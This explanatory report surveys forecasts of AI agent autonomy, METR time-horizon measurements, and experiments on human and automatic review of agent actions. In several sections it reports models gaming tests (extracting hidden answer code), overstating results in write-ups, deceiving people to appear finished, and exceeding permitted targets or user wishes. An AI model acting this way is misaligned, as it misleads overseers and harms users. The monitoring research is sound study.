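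*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated scenario of AI development, includes one of the few forecasts about permission in a side note. It predicted that most people would at first be reluctant to let agents buy things without oversight, but that "automatically allowing small purchases" would become normalized over the next few years as agents became more reliable. This is the first threshold applied to shopping, though the date is loose.

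For a LEAP question in late 2025, experts forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. The question bears indirectly on the second threshold, because five people could not check much of what such a company's agents did, although they could pay contractors to check it.

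In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, said its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government stepping in to slow it (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of its forecasters had already been making that assumption, while the group's supplementary materials implied the opposite. The new condition makes the forecasts clearer, but it leaves out the decisions by companies and governments on which deployment depends.

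LEAP asked experts what share of its panelists would say in 2030 that a "rapid" progress scenario fitted the world best, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. It changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. These are different because an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" might still think the scenario very unlikely.

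### Expert panels

LEAP's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, was 2047. These dates are a poor guide to the first two thresholds, because programmers already let much weaker systems act without per-action approval, and a firm could leave a bookkeeping agent alone for a week long before any single program outperforms professionals in every office job.

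The panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. This forecast is more relevant to the second threshold, since an agent with that ability could take on a day's work as one assignment. It would still fail one such assignment in five, so its owner would want somebody to check the results.

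Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Superforecasters gave 3.5 hours and the public 3. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In 18 days, the record had risen by about 84% of the amount that the experts expected by the end of the year.

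Part of this error came from an outdated starting figure. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since February 24, almost two months before the survey opened. The panelists were predicting a record that an existing model could probably already beat. Forecasts based on public test results will have this problem whenever companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

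If the final figure for 2026 beats the forecasts, it may be hard to say by how much. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model broke the rules of the test more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR warned that the measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such cheating. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

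LEAP's experts had made a larger error a few months earlier, in the survey on AI research and development that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. They predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commented under the report that the section had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump looks smaller when counted in problems, but the small size of the test probably doesn't fully explain an error of five years.

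In an earlier pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate suddenly. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

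When the organizers asked the forecasters to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups' medians became 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what AI would be able to do, though the groups still disagreed widely about how an acceleration would affect society. The numbers are suggestive at best, because there were only eight experts and ten superforecasters, and their forecasts sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

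### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

The largest scored set of short-range forecasts comes from an online survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
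| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
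| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the tests, apart from Cybench. They did worse on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast. Some of that gap comes from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning had assumed it would double or triple.

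The survey respondents were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Yet they underestimated how fast customers would start paying for it. Revenue is the survey's closest measure of use, so slow adoption looks like a weaker obstacle than it did in 2024. But revenue doesn't show how closely customers supervise AI, because a company earns the same subscription fee whether its customer approves every action or none.

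Forecasters gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for "model autonomy" from low to medium in 2025, and it did. OpenAI used that category for dangerous abilities, such as self-improvement or avoiding shutdown, so the higher rating doesn't show how much freedom customers gave its models.

Individual forecasters have erred in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so she was reacting more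 to the direction of change than to the exact number.

A year earlier, it was easy to overestimate progress instead. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled fairly persuasive arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August, but this did not happen. Horizons on METR's tests had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days over the longer run, so progress was faster than usual but there was no great leap. Forecasters who revised their estimates after each impressive or disappointing model would have done worse than those who followed the trend and allowed for some acceleration.

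### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because its claims about agents are dated. In its scenario, AI personal assistants in mid-2025 would order food or add up a budget, ask the user to confirm purchases, and struggle to find a wide audience. Coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs and make substantial changes on their own. By early 2026, the leading agent would resemble "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". AI research would speed up dramatically in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

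The predictions about agents held up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged the prediction about assistants correct, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which came out in July 2025 and did not become widely popular. They also thought coding agents had become more autonomous, as predicted, but did not find that people used them especially heavily through office chat. They were grading their own vague predictions and could have been generous, but Claude Code usage records support their judgment on coding.

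The purchase forecast is unresolved. By the end of 2025, people could shop through Comet without approving the checkout, but that doesn't show that doing so had become normal. The description of a scatterbrained employee also seems to fit later models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

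Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the speed of real progress with the scenario's quantitative predictions. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. The AI Futures Project estimated 70–90% in August. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed a year after publication would take 16 months. The average combines very different measures, such as test scores, company valuations and computing power, but none of them measures supervision. The August review also found predictions for mid-2026 that had clearly failed. As far as the group could tell, China had not merged its AI projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure against current AI agents.

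The AI Futures Project's forecasts for AGI have moved considerably in both directions. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, had given by January 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median about a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

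| Date of forecast | Expected arrival of AGI |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) |

The wording of the milestone varied. The first row refers to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the last two refer to AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Even so, the expected date moved back by more than two years and then forward again within 19 months. Revising a forecast often is better than refusing to change it, but a company that planned its staffing around these dates would have had to change its plans several times.

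In August 2026 the group also published a simple calculation that shows where much of the uncertainty lies. It estimates when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months, and that the milestone needed a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19:

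log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives about May 2028, but the date depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought these figures were too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the gain doubles roughly every three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027, but the staff may overestimate how much AI helps them.

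Less than three months later the group changed its forecast again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

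Most of their methods for dating that milestone pointed to 2027. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027, while extending the speed-ups reported by AI company staff gave mid-2028. The methods share evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The METR estimate was the biggest single influence on the new forecasts, and several methods rely on self-reports from one company's staff. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it were 1.3 times, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have multiplied the rate by only about 1.24, and most of the surprise would disappear.

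If the new forecast is right, it bears mainly on the second threshold inside AI companies. A firm whose AI researchers outperform its human ones has a strong reason to let the AI researchers run long projects alone. It would reach the third threshold only if it also let them choose the research goals or control the computing budget. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow development before such a system exists. If companies did so, the forecast's condition would not be met, and a missed date would not count against it.

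### Company targets, statements of intent and market predictions

A company's target dates for its own products differ from other forecasts because the company decides how much to spend and what counts as success. On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working toward an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki defined the researcher as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

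The second threshold is described as "autonomously delivering", and the users would be OpenAI's own staff, who don't need a regulator's permission to hand a project to an AI system. The targets are therefore better evidence about deployment than most capability forecasts. But there is no agreed test for "intern-level". The first date has passed, and judging whether OpenAI met it requires evidence from inside the company.

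Public targets of this kind have a poor record. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an online scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger with no named authors, had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted one as a success. The misses include Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and the prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site picks the most prominent claims, which are probably less accurate than average, and the verdict on agents depends on what "join the workforce" means. Amodei's prediction may have been early more than wrong, since Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's own code in September.

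Two other company documents directly address permission but give no dates. Anthropic uses *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) to train its general-access models. The document prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight "during this phase" of AI development, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Given this reasoning, the priority could weaken once developers have good evidence of a model's values, but Anthropic has set no deadline or test for that.

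In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also keeps firm boundaries and human oversight in place. That fits a gradual move through the first two thresholds, with agents settling more details themselves while people stay in charge of the goals. Neither document offers much support for a forecast that these companies will soon let models pass the third.

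Gartner, a firm that advises businesses on technology, predicted in June 2025 that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. It also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. The first prediction is about use, but it may never be possible to check because nobody counts day-to-day work decisions. The second could come true as easily in a boom as in a slump, because companies that start many experiments also abandon many of them.

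### AI that needs no people

The longest-range forecasts concern AI systems that people could no longer stop by withholding their labor. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning systems that would run the mines, factories and power plants they depend on and would keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks such systems are more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives them less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

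Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does, and she expects companies to train AI on valuable physical work such as chipmaking. Lee thinks robot hands, batteries and repair costs will take much longer to improve. He recalls seeing a delivery robot six years earlier that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from common. Cotra's strongest reply is that AI might invent better machines, possibly ones based on biology, but that would require research abilities no system has yet shown.

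Self-sufficiency is harder to meet than the third threshold, because an AI system could control money or legal authority while people still did its physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace human workers, but he doubts people would put up with it.

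## Tests of how much AI can do alone

Most of the forecasts that give dates rely on METR's time horizon. This measure is relevant to whether anyone would want to leave an agent alone for a day or a week, but readers who don't know how METR calculates it can easily misread it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, 228 in the version it adopted in January 2026. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.

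METR first finds out how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five hours. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher usually estimates the time. Estimates are common for long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had times from people's actual attempts.

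The AI system then attempts every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with six attempts per task. Each attempt passes or fails. Software and staff check the passes for cheating, and METR normally counts passes achieved by cheating as failures.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to

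p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. METR fits h and β separately to each model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

An AI agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours can succeed consistently at some two-hour tasks and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who could recognise the first group in advance could leave those tasks to the agent, but the time horizon doesn't show which tasks they are.

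### The latest figures

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the estimates in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
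| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The best model for unsupervised work may depend on how often it has to succeed. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The confidence intervals overlap so much that either ranking could be wrong.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and the estimate for Mythos Preview is above that limit. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* therefore reports the result as "at least 16 hours".

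Later models were even harder to measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated often in June, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these measurements robust. In the same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

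The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. METR currently estimates that horizons have doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, compared with less than fourfold a year over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what happens if the human times are less exact than METR's calculation assumes. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR revised its task collection in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

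The figures also apply mainly to software. In a January note, one of the method's main authors estimated that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks (METR, 2026). The same note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. Forecasts of when agents will work alone in offices or kitchens therefore can't use the software figures without adjustment.

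### From 50% to 99%

Few owners would stop checking an agent that fails half the time. According to the January note, some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because failure has serious consequences and the result is hard to verify. METR doesn't publish horizons at such rates, but its formula gives the horizon at any rate once the horizons at two rates are known.

For Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is about 1,045 minutes and the 80% horizon about 186. The ratio between them gives the slope:

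β = ln 4 ÷ ln(1,045 ÷ 186) ≈ 1.386 ÷ 1.726 ≈ 0.803

At 99%, the odds of success are 99 to 1, so the horizon is:

1,045 × (1/99)^(1/0.803) ≈ 3.4 minutes

Another way to get there is to keep halving the task. With this slope, each halving multiplies the odds of success by about 1.745. The odds are even at 1,045 minutes and need to reach 99 to 1, which takes about 8¼ halvings. The same curve gives these horizons:

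| Success rate | Implied horizon for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes |
| 98% | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes |

The 99% figure in the bottom row is a poor guide to real performance. METR fits only two numbers per model, so this figure is extrapolated from the curve's overall shape, not measured separately. If it were right, an owner who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred would have to restrict the model to tiny jobs. For Opus 4.6, a few failures on easy tasks had made the whole curve too shallow. When METR replaced the model's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores as an experiment, the 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to just over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Putting both pairs of numbers through the formula moves the 99% horizon from about 19 seconds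 to nearly four minutes.

That suggests the real 99% horizon may be longer than 3.4 minutes. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, also supports this. It found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at three-minute tasks might therefore do nearly as well at 25-minute ones.

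The error could also go the other way. If a model fails slightly more than 1% of the time on even the most trivial tasks, it has no 99% horizon. People may not be much better. METR cites research suggesting that they fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

There are too few tasks for better curve-fitting to settle the question. The January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR had 228 in total. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of mistakes. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

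### Work that is easy to check

Horizons are much longer when an agent can easily test its own work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that in March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and Redwood thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. Twenty times Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Redwood thought horizons were two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies than on METR's tasks.

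This is because the agent can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad early decision matters less because a later test will probably expose it. Companies can also train models more easily on such tasks, since a computer can score millions of attempts.

Redwood tested how much AI agents could do alone on two software projects that might take between three and 30 person-years. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. The code quality was low, and the agents sometimes treated the work as finished and had to be told to keep going. On an AI research problem that needed good ideas, a similar setup did only as much as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week.

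These are one researcher's estimates, made without timing humans on the same tasks, so the factor of 20 could be far off. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in the internal agents of leading AI companies. These agents could finish projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as rebuilding an existing program, finding security holes or making code run faster. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

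Long unsupervised assignments should therefore appear first in this kind of work, because the agent is more likely to succeed and the owner can run the tests at the end instead of approving each step. In terms of the earlier formula, tests catch more of the errors in the finished product and cost less than a person's time. But Redwood expected large returns from having someone give the agent 15 minutes of advice a day, about 3% of an eight-hour working day. Many firms would keep a person involved for that little time, so their agents would fall just short of the second threshold.

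Work that is easy to check can still be unsafe to delegate. For example, an agent can easily confirm that it has broken into a computer network, but the network's owner would want to be consulted before it tried.

### Open-ended research

The results are worse when nobody can write a good test in advance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

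The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This may be a bigger problem for supervision than the low scores, because a manager at the second threshold who relied on the write-ups would have been misled. Checking them would have meant repeating the measurements, which would have used up part of the time the agent had saved.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which people had done work but not yet published it. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, though the results suggest that the agents' difficulty was with parts of the research other than engineering.

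METR found a similar weakness in its November tests. In the update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task had models design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Earlier, in an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

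Human review of research directions is likely to last longer than human review of code. Programmers can test code without trusting whoever wrote it, but researchers have no comparable way to check whether a research direction is worth a year of effort.

### Permission, damage and cheating

A time horizon doesn't determine how much freedom an owner should or will give an agent. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person during the work. The January note points out that it would therefore be unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives. Doubling the horizon also wouldn't halve the need for people. An agent might ask for help half as often, but the remaining problems would probably be more complicated and take longer to solve.

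Pass-or-fail scoring also treats all failures alike. Suppose two agents each fail one task in five, but one stops and reports that it is stuck, while the other sometimes deletes the customer database. They could have the same 80% horizon, but a company should not supervise them in the same way. The chance of failing a test differs from the chance of causing harm, so it can't be used as p in the formula for when a review is worthwhile. The score also leaves out the size of the loss, because a database deleted in METR's tests is a copy that someone can restore.

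An agent can also pass a test while doing harm. METR's *Progress Report* found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or appear to finish. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

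OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its public products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test was the developer's own and covered only one kind of overreach. Even if a model completed 300 varied trials without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, an agent given 1,000 difficult assignments a year would overstep about ten times.

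## Experiments on whether people catch harmful actions

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people who had to approve an agent's actions stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Anthropic published the result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) on August 7, a week before it began making automatic review the default for most of its subscribers.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

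Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of automatic review on the same commands.

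The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and automatic review blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number that only the program blocked (800) and the number that only a person refused (6). Subtraction fills in the rest:

| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

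Having a person check whatever the program let through would have raised the catch rate in this experiment only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the program's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if they had done as well on those as they did overall. The testers and the program tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands looked more ordinary than the others.

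Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The program's refusal rate stayed flat. By the earlier formula, the drop in the testers' rate more than triples the loss needed to justify a review.

The drop suggests fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compared different people at different points instead of tracking anyone as they tired. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to make the swap. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who clicked fastest, haste would account for some of the difference. Fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early on. Regular breaks might bring a tired reviewer's catch rate back to 17%, which is still very low.

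### Would owners do better than testers?

With so many testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But people guarding their own work might behave differently. A programmer who might lose a week's work, or her employer's customer database, has more reason to read a prompt than someone paid to work on a stranger's code. A tester may also assume that nothing in a test environment matters. However, people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual. People guarding their own work would probably do better than the testers, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

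The testers' background matters too, because someone who tests apps for a living may not recognise a destructive command that a system administrator would spot at once. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but its chart calls them "paid developers", according to Willison (2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Because it wrote the program's rules, the commands it considers clearly dangerous are likely to be ones the program handles well. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the program missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Some of those actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions in real work. Anthropic wrote at the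 time that automatic review was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if an attentive person does much better than the testers did.

The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100% without getting any work done. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the program wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff, but the August article gives no such figure for the testers.

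Willison, an independent developer, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe, but he points to the 11% of commands that the program missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Outside evaluations, including *Measuring the Permission Gate* and *Shall We Approve?* (2026), also found harmful actions that automatic review missed. None of these objections comes close to closing the 75-percentage-point gap, but they do make 13.6% a poor estimate of what people in general can catch.

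### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least that serious that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under automatic review.

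This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode. Automatic review was still optional, and the people who switched it on may have been more experienced or may have kept their agents away from live databases, so their sessions could have been safer under either mode.

Different flagging rates could also produce a gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, and caught every harmful session in both modes, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm, even though harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in either mode, so readers can't rule this out.

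The program's advantage may also be larger per action than per session, because agents can work longer without interruption under automatic review and so have more chances to do harm in each session. Under manual approval, some commands ran without a person seeing them. By June, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. The 6.3% therefore reflects manual approval as people use it. That is the right comparison for choosing a default setting, but it can't show what careful approval would achieve.

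### Older research on automation and attention

Psychologists had found similar problems in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports that people get worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. People also watch a reliable machine less closely than an unreliable one, a tendency researchers call automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

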